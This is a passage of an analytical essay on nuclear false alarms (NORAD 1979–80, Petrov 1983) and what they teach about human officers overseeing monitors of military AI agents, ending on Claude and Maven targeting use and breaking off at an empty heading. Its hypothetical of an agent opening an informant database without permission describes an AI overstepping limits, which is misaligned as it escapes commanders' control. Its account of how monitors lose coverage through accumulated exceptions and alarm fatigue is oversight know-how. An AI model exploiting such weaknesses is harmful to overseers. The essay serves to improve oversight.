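SAC had telephoned NORAD at the start and learned that it had no sign of a launch. By the time of the threat assessment conference, Hart and Goldwater write, all the posts believed that the data were wrong. The duty officer called the conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the Pacific Command treated such a conference as a signal to launch its airborne command post, so the aircraft took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no attack. It stayed up for several hours. In Washington, the president's emergency aircraft taxied into position for take-off and stopped there, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown.

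After 3 June, NORAD's engineers installed software to catch the error if it returned. They then ran the system in the same configuration as on 3 June, hoping to find the faulty part. On the afternoon of 6 June the error returned, the software did not catch it in time, and SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. This time NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC's alert ended after 17 minutes.

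The sources differ on parts of this third alarm. Hart and Goldwater put its start at 3:38 p.m., while NORAD's own chronology, *3/6 June False Indications*, appears to put it at 3:49. More importantly, *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, lists 6 June as a fifth threat assessment conference. This is probably a mistake, because the NORAD chronology and Brown's memorandum mention only a missile display conference, and the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, says the alarm did not reach the higher level.

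Some doubt also remains about whether the 46-cent chip caused the failure. Hart and Goldwater name it as the cause and describe the events of 6 June as a successful attempt to reproduce the fault. In July, however, Brown told Carter that NORAD had not been able to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. Both statements can be true, since a part may fail in a running system and then work on a test bench. Four separate analyses ruled out tarnish on the chip's pins as the reason. GAO put more of the blame on the lack of software checks on outgoing messages. That diagnosis seems more useful, because any chip can fail, and this one could raise an alarm only because nothing compared outgoing messages with the data behind them.

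### The telephone call to Brzezinski

Robert Gates, who served on Carter's National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA, told the best-known story about these alarms in a 1996 memoir, though the date of the events is uncertain. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

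The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to 9 November 1979. *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019), an essay revised in 2020 after the Archive had released more documents, dates it to 3 June 1980. The essay still gives simulation software as the cause, but that explanation fits only the November alarm.

June seems the more likely date. The alarm of 3 June came in the middle of the night, and Odom later wrote that he had monitored that night's "eerie" conference call. The figure of 2,200 also fits a chip that turned zeros into 2s, whereas the November screens showed 1,400 missiles. But the figure of 250 does not fit that fault, and Brzezinski's own fact sheet on 3 June mentions no such call. If the story is accurate for either date, a false alarm came within about a minute of reaching the president even though officers in the command posts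 had doubted it almost from the start.

### How the officers knew

Hart and Goldwater write that the command posts dismissed the June data within minutes because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts saw different numbers. Brown added that the sensors' readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so officers did not have to search for them.

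Of these checks, only the satellites and radars would have worked in both years, because their data reached the posts without passing through NORAD's computers. In November 1979 the test scenario was realistic, and several posts saw the same attack because they all received it from NORAD, so their agreement was not evidence that the attack was real. Two AI monitors that read the same text may likewise agree on the same mistake.

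Officers could also check a warning against the order in which sensors should report. In June 1978, a computer error at one radar led to a seven-minute threat assessment conference. Odom (1978) explained to Brzezinski in *Daily Report Item* that an attack was very unlikely from the start because that radar was one of the last in the warning sequence. Satellites and other radars should have detected real missiles first.

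Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, and that the system as a whole had worked because people recognized the computer's errors. The evidence supports this for those two days. But the posts took 33 minutes to close the 3 June incident, slightly longer than a Soviet land-based missile would have needed to arrive. The senators noticed some confusion even after everyone had agreed that the data were false. The alarms also came in peacetime, with no Soviet test launch under way to complicate the assessment.

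The duty officer's closest equivalent to a direct sensor would be the informant database's own access log, provided the officer can read it without going through the monitor. The officer could immediately tell from the log whether the agent had opened the database, but not whether the commander had allowed it. NORAD's officers had to establish only whether missiles were in the air, and they had instruments built for that.

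### What had weakened before June 1980

The officers' good judgement made up for several failures of preparation. Before June 1980, nobody kept records of false warnings caused by the computers or communications equipment. NORAD's spokesmen thought there might be two or three a year. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) told Carter there had been seven false alarms since 1960, but at two or three a year there would have been 36 to 54. The two figures may refer to different kinds of events. Without records, nobody could explain the difference or tell whether the equipment was getting worse.

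NORAD had also seen the danger of testing software on the live system. Before November 1979 it had asked for a separate test computer but did not receive one because of "lack of funds". NORAD's staff told Senator Hart this when he visited after the November alarm, according to a message that the National Security Archive published. The search for the faulty chip in June also took place on the live system, which is why it sent bomber crews to their aircraft a second time.

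The November alarm led to an argument about whether such events mattered. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and complained that, according to reports, nobody had informed America's leaders. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign and wanted a sharp reply. Marshall Shulman, the secretary of state's adviser on Soviet affairs, disagreed, asking in a State Department (1979) memorandum whether Americans would not worry about a similar alarm in the Soviet Union. He added that false alerts of this kind were not rare and that the "complacency" about handling them was disturbing.

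The crews' quick reactions suggest that they had not grown careless. Shulman was not in the command posts, and his one sentence in a memorandum is not evidence that they had. His criticism better fits the officials above them. Brown had drawn "considerable reassurance" from the November alarm because the safeguards had worked, and called the system fundamentally sound. By 7 June, after three more alarms in ten days, he was telling Carter that the situation was very serious. Each successful recovery had been a reason to trust the people but also to worry about the equipment. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, later argued that defence officials blamed single chips and tapes for organisational failures.

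### Repairs

NORAD first switched to its backup computer, which used different hardware and software and avoided the faulty part. The switch left staff without some of the displays that helped them assess an attack in detail. The command posts also opened a permanent voice line so that any of them could quickly tell the others that a display was false.

The most instructive repair replaced the line-check message, which had looked like an attack warning with zeros in it, with a plain communications message with no mention of missiles. A single wrong digit could then no longer turn a line check into an attack warning. Monitors of AI agents may also need to send regular signals, since otherwise nobody can tell a monitor with nothing to report from a broken one. NORAD's experience is a good reason to make those signals look nothing like alarms.

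Engineers also gave NORAD a display of what it was sending to the other posts. Until then, NORAD could not see the false numbers on SAC's screen and could only report that its own screen was clear. New software traced each message through its preparation to check that the output matched the input, and an alarm sounded at NORAD whenever a real warning went out. According to GAO, NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning. That should stop many false warnings, but it also means one more person must act before a true warning reaches the bombers.

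The separate test centre, a working copy of NORAD's computers at another site in Colorado Springs, finally began operating on 29 September 1980. It cost $16 million, and approvals that would normally have taken 12 to 18 months took less than two. GAO judged that a false alarm like the one in November 1979 should not recur, since nobody would now test software on the live system.

None of this could prevent alarms that start with the sensors. GAO accepted that false launch reports like the one caused by the falling rocket could happen again, because no system can cover every exception. In July, Brown warned Carter to expect another false alert one day from some unrelated malfunction. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980, though without setting off alerts.

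### The danger of disbelieving a real attack

The last important repair changed what SAC did when a warning appeared. Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had to alert the bomber crews on any indication of an attack. Brown explained to Carter that some armed bombers had always been in the air in the 1950s and 1960s, but now they waited on the ground, where missiles could destroy them, so it made sense to start the engines even for a warning that was probably false. This fit the rule for doubtful alarms given earlier, because starting the engines was a small step to take against a possible catastrophe. Crews practised it often and could shut the engines down within minutes.

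The American alerts carried some risk. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their warning systems and respond with an alert of their own, and an official could not promise that this would never happen.

After the June alarms, SAC's duty officer under most conditions had to compare NORAD's warning with the sensors' direct reports before alerting the crews. NORAD's chronology describes the new rule similarly, with SAC waiting until either NORAD reported enough confidence in its system or the direct data supported the warning. The sensors had shown nothing in both June incidents, so this rule should have kept the crews in their barracks. But in a real attack, the check would use up warning time. Radar might give only three to seven minutes' warning of a missile from a submarine near the coast, and a one-minute check would take a good part of that.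 The rule also depends on working sensors, so an enemy who could blind the satellites and the coastal radars might delay the bombers.

On 7 June, Brown promised Carter that safeguards would prevent any irreversible action on doubtful data, then wrote that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms "cause a real alarm to be ignored". He feared this opposite error, the cry-wolf effect, even though the crews had just responded within two minutes. Brown left this fear out of the points he suggested a week later for answering questions from the press. There he addressed only the danger of believing a false alarm, and gave an assurance that human safeguards would catch every one.

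The records do not show whether alert fatigue had begun. SAC's crews started their engines about as fast on 6 June as on 3 June, so the response had not weakened at the lowest level. Higher up, it was much smaller the second time. There was no threat assessment conference, and the president's emergency aircraft did not move. NORAD may have learned well from the first alarm, since it knew about the fault and was trying to reproduce it, or its staff may have been getting into the habit of assuming that strange numbers meant a bad chip. Two incidents three days apart are too little evidence to tell which explanation is right, and a fair test would have required a real attack or a convincing imitation of one.

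Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers, who had been good at recognising false data, could also have dealt with a real attack that came just after stray data, while they were still looking for the fault. The senators had no answer. They saw that checklists would help people under extreme pressure, but doubted that anyone could write one for every sequence of events, and they asked whether controllers' training struck the right balance between following a checklist and using judgement.

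The same problem could arise in the headquarters with the AI agent. Suppose the monitor has raised five false alarms in an hour because of a known fault, engineers are working on it, and the agent then opens the informant database without permission. The officer could easily blame the sixth alarm on the same fault, even though this one is real. Planting one dangerous request during a quiet week would not show how officers behave in that situation. A command would need a separate rehearsal, with a run of false alarms that have an obvious technical cause, followed by a true one before the repair is finished.

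## The Soviet false alarm of 1983 and the dispute over what near misses teach

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker that received the reports, correctly decided that they were false and told headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. Unlike NORAD's officers, who had worked as a group and could compare several sensors, Petrov had to judge largely alone, using a new system that he knew to be unreliable. Admirers later called him the man who saved the world, which may exaggerate how close the Soviet Union came to firing.

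### A satellite system with known faults

The satellites belonged to a network called Oko, an old Russian word for "eye". *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that nine satellites took turns watching the American missile fields. They looked towards the edge of the Earth at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. The angle also meant that sunlight reflected from clouds would pass through a lot of air, which would absorb much of it before it reached the satellite.

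*History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) reports that the Soviet armed forces put the Oko early-warning system on combat duty in 1982, although its satellites and software kept failing. Only seven of the first 13 satellites worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite also carried a charge that blew it up if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of 31 had blown up this way by the time engineers removed the charges in 1983.

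Podvig's source for the malfunctions is a 1993 memoir by Yuri Votintsev, a former commander of the Soviet missile-defence forces, who first disclosed the false alarm. Votintsev's testimony is valuable because most other details about that night come from interviews Petrov gave years later. Petrov was also an unusually well-informed witness. His main job was to improve Oko's software, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), and he worked regular 12-hour shifts in the bunker to keep up with the system.

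### What Petrov could check

Petrov described the alarm in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). A siren sounded and a red screen showed the word "launch". The reliability of the report was at its highest level. A minute later the siren went off again for a second missile. After the fifth, the computers changed the message to "missile strike".

Accounts differ on what other evidence Petrov had. He told the BBC that a separate group of specialists, also watching the American missile forces, had registered no missiles. But the rules treated them as a support service and required the duty officer to decide from the computer's readings. GBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017), which draws on a 2016 interview, reports that Petrov checked readings from additional satellites, which seemed to confirm the attack. RFE/RL reports that ground radars had not confirmed the launches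 even minutes later.

All three accounts could be true, since they concern different instruments. The BBC calls the specialists "satellite radar operators", but Oko's satellites detected heat and light. The specialists may have been watching images from the satellites' smaller wide-angle telescopes, which Podvig describes as an auxiliary channel for operators. If so, their images came from a different instrument than the one that raised the alarm, though probably on the same satellite.

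The absence of missiles on ground radar was much weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds. According to Forden, Podvig and Postol, the satellites could give Soviet leaders about 30 minutes' warning and the radars about 15. The radars therefore could not have detected real missiles until about 15 minutes into their flight, and Petrov decided in about five minutes.

Let q be the chance that a second sensor would already have detected a real attack. If that sensor never raises false alarms, the lack of a detection multiplies the odds of an attack by 1 − q. Five minutes after the first report, q was close to zero for the radars, so the lack of a detection left the odds almost unchanged. After 20 minutes, q might have been 0.95, and no detection would have cut the odds to a twentieth of their previous value. NORAD's officers had an advantage because their satellites should have detected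 real launches almost at once.

### Why he disbelieved the alarm

Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alarm was that it reported only five missiles. His training had taught him that an American attack would be massive, and he thought nobody would start a war with five. He also distrusted the new system. Finally, he told the BBC that the report was suspiciously strong, because it had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he doubted that a real target could have passed them all in those conditions.

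Petrov described his confidence differently at different times. In the 2016 interview he said that he had decided more by gut feeling than by logic and did not want to cause a third world war. In 2013 he put the odds that the alarm was false at 50–50. These later statements may be more honest than the tidy argument about five missiles, or his memory may have changed over 30 years.

The number of missiles was probably his best evidence because it did not depend on any sensor working properly, but it did depend on a guess about the enemy's plan. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that in 1995 Russian radar crews saw a Norwegian research rocket whose flight resembled that of a single American missile fired to blind their radars with a high-altitude nuclear explosion. That alarm was false too, but an officer who dismissed every small attack would also dismiss the first shot of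 an attack that began this way.

The BBC article says that Petrov decided not to report the missiles to his superiors, but also that he phoned the duty officer at army headquarters. The likely explanation is that he reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Russia Matters and Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* both report that the alert went automatically to the General Staff, the top military command. Forden and colleagues think this possible, because Petrov recalled that the General Staff was calling him for more information. His superiors therefore probably already had the alarm, and Petrov contributed a judgment about whether it was real. He waited another 23 minutes to be sure that no missiles were going to land.

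### Sunlight on clouds

Forden and colleagues give a convincing reconstruction in which sunlight reflected from clouds caused the alarm, but they call it a guess. Many other accounts state it as fact. When the alarm sounded, the satellite Cosmos 1382, the Malmstrom missile base in Montana and the sun were in line. High clouds over the base, if there were any, could have acted like mirrors and sent far more light towards the satellite than clouds normally do. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to reduce reflections, but it would then have made them worse. In their reconstruction, the computer counted more launches as different clouds reflected the sun. Podvig also reports that the software could not handle reflected sunlight properly.

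As support, Forden and colleagues note that the Soviet Union placed a warning satellite in a second type of orbit the next year. It could watch the same missile fields from a different angle, so sunlight could not produce a false signal in both views at once. But Podvig's history shows that the Soviet Union had registered positions in that orbit in 1981 and had planned to start using some of them in 1982. The new satellite would have helped with reflections, but it may have been a delayed part of the original plan rather than a response to the alarm.

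### How near was a launch?

According to the BBC, Soviet protocol called for nuclear retaliation, and popular accounts often assume that missiles would have flown if Petrov had confirmed the attack. This would have required launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads land. Blair (2014) writes that the Soviet Union adopted that policy, following the United States. He adds that Soviet leaders refused to delegate the authority to launch, so the decision was far above Petrov's level.

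Podvig (2003), in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, disagrees with Blair about the policy, arguing that Soviet planners never made launch on warning their main option and that the warning system was not good enough for it. The radar network had gaps, and the satellites could not see missiles launched from submarines. The system's main task was to detect a massive attack. Planners apparently believed that enough weapons would survive a small attack for the Soviet Union to retaliate afterwards. They also expected any war to follow hours or days of tension, which would give them time to prepare.

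After Petrov's command centre, the higher centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff would also have assessed the alarm. If Podvig is right, a satellite report could at most have led to a preliminary command that made the forces ready to retaliate, and nobody would have fired until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. RFE/RL quotes a 2006 statement by Russia's UN mission that no decision to use nuclear weapons could rest on a single source of data. The Russian government had an obvious interest in saying so, but the statement fits Podvig's account.

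However, Soviet leaders were frightened in 1983 and might not have followed doctrine. A few weeks before the alarm, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that some senior Soviet officials feared a Western nuclear strike under cover of NATO's exercises that autumn. The former KGB general Oleg Kalugin thought the danger was that the leadership might attack first.

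Podvig's argument seems stronger for this alarm, because five missiles reported by one unproven system gave the leaders little reason to fire before checking. The argument is less reassuring about a larger false alarm. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake if the reflections had produced hundreds of reports, and Petrov could not then have cited the small number of missiles as a reason for doubt.

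### A reprimand over the logbook

Petrov recalled that Votintsev praised him at first. He said he was promised a reward that never came. Investigators then pressed him about why he had not written down events as they happened, and he received an official reprimand for mistakes in the logbook. The army later moved him to another post, and he retired early.

Petrov believed that the investigators wanted to blame a person because the alternative was to admit that the army had rushed a faulty system into service. He told an interviewer in 2004 that if he had received an honour, "someone would have had to take the rap", probably including influential scientists who had designed the system. Less is known about what happened to the designers, though a semi-official Russian history mentions a stern conversation between the defence minister and the chief designer. Most of this account comes from Petrov,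 who had reason to feel bitter.

The investigators had a point about the logbook, because a good record from that night might have settled whether other satellites seemed to confirm the attack. But an officer should not have to write notes during the most important five minutes of his career, and punishing him for failing to do so gives other officers a reason to pass the next doubtful alarm upwards without comment. Petrov kept silent for ten years because he thought the failure shameful for the army.

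Researchers who study unusually safe organisations often tell a story with the opposite ending. A sailor on an American aircraft carrier reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The officers diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they publicly commended the sailor. The delay was expensive, but everyone on board learned that it was safe to report a mistake.

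The duty officer overseeing the AI agent should therefore not have to keep the record by hand. Software can save the alarm, the documents the officer opened and the decision, and the officer can add the reason after the two minutes are over. The command can then discipline officers who never looked at the evidence without punishing those who looked and judged wrongly.

Unequal blame can also lead an officer to depart from the response rule described earlier. An officer who faces an inquiry after every mistaken override, but never after a needless halt, will probably halt the agent on much weaker alarms than the rule recommends. If commanders complain only about delays, the officer will probably let the agent continue in some cases when it should be halted.

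### Did the safeguards work?

After the NORAD alarms, American officials trusted their officers to recognise false warnings, much as Petrov's admirers later credited him with doing. Secretary of State Edmund Muskie told the Soviet ambassador in June 1980 that false signals would not create a danger of war because a human being would judge them, according to a document published by the National Security Archive. Brown, Hart and Goldwater agreed because officers had recognised each false alarm within minutes and nobody had taken an irreversible step.

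Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) is more critical. On 3 June 1980, NORAD judged the data false a minute after the first conference began, yet nine minutes later the Pentagon's duty officer raised the conference to a higher level. Podvig sees no reasonable explanation for that step. The senators explained it as a way to close the incident, which he calls far too generous. The officers had direct sensor data showing no attack but still gave much weight to a display of random numbers. Podvig thinks it might have helped if their checklists had allowed them to say that they did not trust the machine.

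That criticism is partly fair, because the higher conference sent up an aircraft unnecessarily. But the officers let the display influence only their choice of precautions, and a few extra precautions are worth taking if one alarm in a career might be real.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan looks beyond the conduct of individual officers and argues that the alarms were symptoms of serious flaws in the design of the command system. He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had argued that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to intervene. In Sagan's view, the alarms could have ended worse if a Soviet missile test or a political crisis had coincided with them, and officials were reluctant to learn from them because they had persuaded themselves that the system was foolproof.

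Sagan wrote partly against high-reliability theory, which grew out of research by Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and others at Berkeley. They studied organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that these organisations trained constantly, kept spare equipment, had people who could cover for one another, rewarded the reporting of errors, and let the person with the most relevant knowledge take charge in an emergency. La Porte objected that Sagan had attributed a stronger theory to the researchers than they held. They had described how some organisations achieve a good record, without claiming that others could copy it or that the record would last.

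The NORAD false alarms support both sides. Separate sensors exposed each computer error, as high-reliability theory predicts. However, the June alarms came from a message meant to check that the lines were working, so a precaution created a new way to fail. This is one of Sagan's main points about adding safety devices. Repairs also tended to address the last failure. Within seven months of the test-data alarm, a faulty chip caused another one.

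The Soviet case is harder for high-reliability theory to explain. Petrov's knowledge of the software was the kind of expertise the theory values, but he had no authority to rely on it because his rules required him to decide based on the computer's readings. He said he was the only officer on the team with a civilian education, and that a colleague would probably have raised the alarm. If that is true, a good outcome at his level depended on who happened to be on shift. The higher command centres provided redundancy, but nobody knows how well they would have judged a report that Petrov had confirmed.

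Blair saw a different problem, which better-trained officers could not solve. In the late 1970s, American planners adopted an option to launch missiles while an attack was still under way. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Blair believed this weakened an important safeguard, the practice of waiting for confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already happened. Officers' skill at recognising false alarms is less useful when the war plan gives them no time to assess a warning.

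This last criticism may apply most directly to military AI. If a commander wants target options in seconds, a monitor that needs two minutes of human attention loses much of its value, however good the officer is. Besides training the officer better, the command can decide that certain actions should wait.

### How warning signs become normal

The officials Sagan described noticed failures but were too confident about them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how an organisation can stop seeing a failure as a failure. She studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings that sealed joints in the booster rockets had been damaged on earlier flights. Each time, engineers analysed the damage, found what seemed to be an adequate safety margin, and accepted it. The next case of damage then looked normal.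 Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and argued in a 1996 book that it could happen without anyone cheating or knowingly breaking the rules.

Oko's entry into service fits this pattern fairly well, since the armed forces had years of evidence that its satellites and software failed. NORAD fits it less clearly. Its staff had treated false computer messages as random failures and kept no record of them, but they investigated the brief false display of 28 May, which suggests that they had not simply accepted such errors. Hindsight is also a problem, because every large system in service has known faults, and most of those faults never cause a disaster.

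Normalisation differs from alert fatigue, in which a tired officer stops paying attention. Vaughan's engineers paid close attention and reached a series of conclusions that seemed reasonable, so rest and fewer alarms would not have helped them.

A monitor for AI agents could decline in the same way. Suppose the monitor keeps flagging agents that check a source's reliability, so reviewers add an exception for those queries. Later they extend the exception to new databases, and then to agents working for other units. Each change removes alarms that were false. After a year, the query to the informant database may raise no alarm, even though nobody decided that agents should have free access to informants' names.

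Reviewing only the latest exception would probably miss this. The command would have to compare the current monitor with the original, for instance by running both twice a year on the same set of known misbehaviour. If the original caught 90 cases in 100 and the current one catches 70, somebody should have to justify the total loss, not just the most recent change.

### What a record without disasters proves

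Forden counts four serious false alarms between the nuclear powers, in November 1979, June 1980, September 1983 and January 1995. None led to war, but that record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each alarm had a 10 percent chance of causing a war, the chance of four passing without one would be 66 percent. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, it would be 99.6 percent. A pessimist who believed the first figure and an optimist who believed the second would both have expected no war, so the record should do little to settle their disagreement. At 95 percent confidence, four alarms without a war are consistent with a risk of up to 53 percent per alarm.

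A further difficulty is that if one of these alarms had led to a full-scale nuclear war, there might be nobody left to write about the other three. Any historian who can study the record will therefore find no such war in it, whether the risk was large or small.

Other selection effects make the danger look greater than it was. Writers choose dramatic cases and rarely discuss the thousands of routine conferences that NORAD handled without trouble. They also have a reason to exaggerate the danger in Petrov's case, because the story is more compelling if the world was minutes from destruction. So the famous near misses are a poor sample for estimating how often officers judge well or how often their judgement alone prevents a disaster.

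The Challenger engineers ran into a similar selection problem the night before the launch, when they debated whether cold weather made damage to the O-rings worse. The flights with damage, taken alone, show no clear link with temperature. The link became obvious when the presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. All four of the coldest flights had damage, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones.

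A record of near misses leaves out the warnings that ended badly. The Patriot crews of 2003 trusted their system too much and killed three airmen. An American lieutenant in Hawaii made the opposite mistake on 7 December 1941. Two soldiers at a radar station reported a large group of aircraft to him, which was the first wave of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. He assumed it was a flight of American bombers due that morning and told the soldiers not to worry.

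The lieutenant's reasoning was similar to Petrov's. Each had new equipment, a plausible innocent explanation and no quick way to confirm the report. If the missiles of 1983 had been real, textbooks might now cite Petrov's belief that nobody starts a war with five of them as an example of wishful thinking. His decision still looks better than the lieutenant's, because he had more specific reasons for doubt and worked hard to examine the report. But their reputations differ mostly because the lieutenant dismissed a real attack and Petrov dismissed a false alarm.

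Analysts can partly avoid the problem by asking how many more things would have had to go wrong. RAND, a research organisation, found no consistently used American method for assessing the risk of accidental nuclear war. It uses fault trees, diagrams that trace a disaster back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. For the 1983 alarm to lead to war, Petrov or his superiors would have had to believe it, and Soviet leaders would have had to fire before radar could show that the satellite warning was false. Listing these steps shows that Blair and Podvig disagree mostly about the last one. But analysts still have to estimate the probability of each step, often with little data.

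A command with AI monitors can learn from its mistakes more easily than a nuclear historian can learn from near misses, because it will survive most of them and can count them. It should judge an override by what the officer knew at the time, even when the agent's action turned out to be harmless. An officer who approved the informant query without reading it made a bad decision, even if the commander had authorised the query.

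### Which error is safe with an AI monitor?

People sometimes cite Petrov as proof that an officer should be ready to disbelieve a machine. Whether that is wise depends on what happens if the officer is wrong. In Petrov's case, disbelief was probably the safer mistake. If the five missiles had been real, the leadership would have lost some warning, but the country could still have retaliated. Confirming a false alarm could have added to the pressure for nuclear war. Even at 50–50 odds that the attack was real, disbelief was the better choice if confirming a false alarm would have done more harm than dismissing a real attack.

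| Warning | Cost of wrongly disbelieving it | Cost of wrongly believing it |
|---|---|---|
| Petrov's satellites report five missiles | Less warning of a small attack | More pressure to start a nuclear war |
| NORAD's display tells bomber crews of an attack | Missiles may destroy the bombers on the ground | The crews start their engines, then stop them |
| A monitor flags the query for informants' names | Dozens of people may read the names | The launcher may escape and fire again |
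| A monitor flags a target list that leaves out doubtful reports | The commander may strike the wrong people | The strike waits, and the target may move |

Disbelieving a warning was not always safe even in the nuclear case, because the bomber crews had good reason to act on a doubtful one. An officer who learned from Petrov only that alarms tend to be false would apply the wrong lesson to an AI monitor, where dismissing an alarm usually lets the agent continue.

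The comparison also wrongly equates the monitor with Oko. Oko reported an enemy attack, and acting on its report could have killed millions. Its counterpart in the headquarters is the AI agent, which identifies where the enemy is and what the commander might strike. The monitor is closer to the specialists who told Petrov that they saw no missiles. An officer who wanted to follow Petrov's example would therefore be sceptical of the agent's target list and grateful for a second source that gave reason to doubt it.

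The case can also be read more generally, as a lesson that officers should check alarms against independent evidence instead of habitually believing or doubting them. Forden's review supports this. In three of the four false alarms, officers decided not to respond after satellites showed no massive attack. The exception was 1983, when the satellites themselves were wrong. For the duty officer, the nearest equivalents to such independent evidence are the access log and the record of the commander's orders mentioned earlier.

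A second source is useful only if it would probably look different when the alarm is true than when it is false. Suppose 60 percent of authorised queries have a written permission, because commanders often give permission by voice, and unauthorised queries never have one. If the duty officer finds no written permission, the odds of misbehaviour rise by a factor of only 2.5 (1 divided by 0.4). If the command recorded 98 percent of permissions, finding none would raise the odds fiftyfold. Better records of ordinary orders could therefore help the officer more than another monitor.

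A default is still necessary because independent evidence sometimes will not arrive within two minutes. Petrov had to decide before the radars could help him, and the officer may fail to reach the commander. The choice of default then depends on the consequences listed in the table, which differ between tasks. For the informant query, the default could be the hold on documents described earlier. For the target list, the command could let the agent finish the list but require someone to check the missing reports before a strike.

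Technical progress may also make independent evidence harder to find. Podvig asks what would have happened in 1980 if the false display had shown a sophisticated AI system's assessment instead of a row of numbers. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there knew how the system had reached its conclusion. A monitor that gives the duty officer a persuasive paragraph about the agent's motives creates the same problem, so it should also show the query, the time and the rule the query seems to break.

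Podvig suggests giving officers an option for when they do not trust the machine. This would also be useful with monitors for military AI, provided that choosing it does not simply silence the alarm. Petrov had to go against his instructions to act on his doubts, as did the Pentagon officer who waited for a second radar in October 1979. A command can't count on the next officer doing the same, or being right. It could instead let the officer declare the monitor unreliable, which would call in a second person and block irreversible actions by the agent until someone had checked both the monitor and the agent.

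## What is known about oversight of military AI now in use

American forces already use AI to help choose targets in war, and the Pentagon has announced agents similar to the one in the invented headquarters. Officials have published many figures on how fast these systems work but very few on how people check them.

### Claude and Maven in the war with Iran

During Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, planners at US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System. Kane and Chaudhry report that the planners generated and ranked about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. According to the legal journal Just Security, the first day's total was ten times what planners could have processed before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry also cite the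 book *Project Maven* for a pace of 5,000 targets in one day.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how operators use Maven to assess targets. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target. The operator selects one, sees which nearby forces could strike it, and compares the options, for example by how long each would take. In 2024, Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources. The count of 1,000 targets covers this whole system, so it does not measure Claude's contribution.

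A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, and 5,000 is one every 17 seconds. Many officers work in parallel, so these averages do not show how long anyone looked at a target. If a careful check takes ten minutes, 1,000 targets need 167 hours of checking, or about 21 people on eight-hour shifts, and 5,000 need about 104 people. A large headquarters could probably find 21 people, so the pace on the first day does not by itself show that the checks were careless.

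The Army's targeting goals are harder to reconcile with careful checking. According to Breaking Defense, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the agency that runs part of Maven, told a conference that Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 good decisions about targets in one hour. Even at two minutes per decision, that would take 34 people working at once without a break.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed in March that the command used AI to sift data and said that people always make the final decision to strike, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. The officers who make that decision are therefore an important runtime check on Maven, as the Patriot crews were on their software. How well they can check it depends on what they can see besides Maven's own display.

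### Agents that offer options within seconds

Maven's operators work through a target step by step, whereas the agents in the newer Agent Network will search intelligence systems continuously and bring options to commanders. The Department of War is developing the network with its Pacific, Southern and European commands, Palantir, and a smaller company, Lumbra. In its announcement, the department promises rigorous testing and oversight during development and use, but does not describe a monitor or what would happen if an agent went beyond its instructions.

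It is also unclear how far the work has progressed. Agent Network is one of seven priority projects, and the department set a July 2026 deadline for their first demonstrations. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status.

Many other agents may get less attention than Agent Network. An intelligence security official who does not work on it told Defense One (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*) that offices across the department were starting to use agents. The official was enthusiastic about letting people build their own, but acknowledged that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge. A monitor can't watch an agent that nobody has connected to it, so a command would first need a list of its agents.

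### What the rules require

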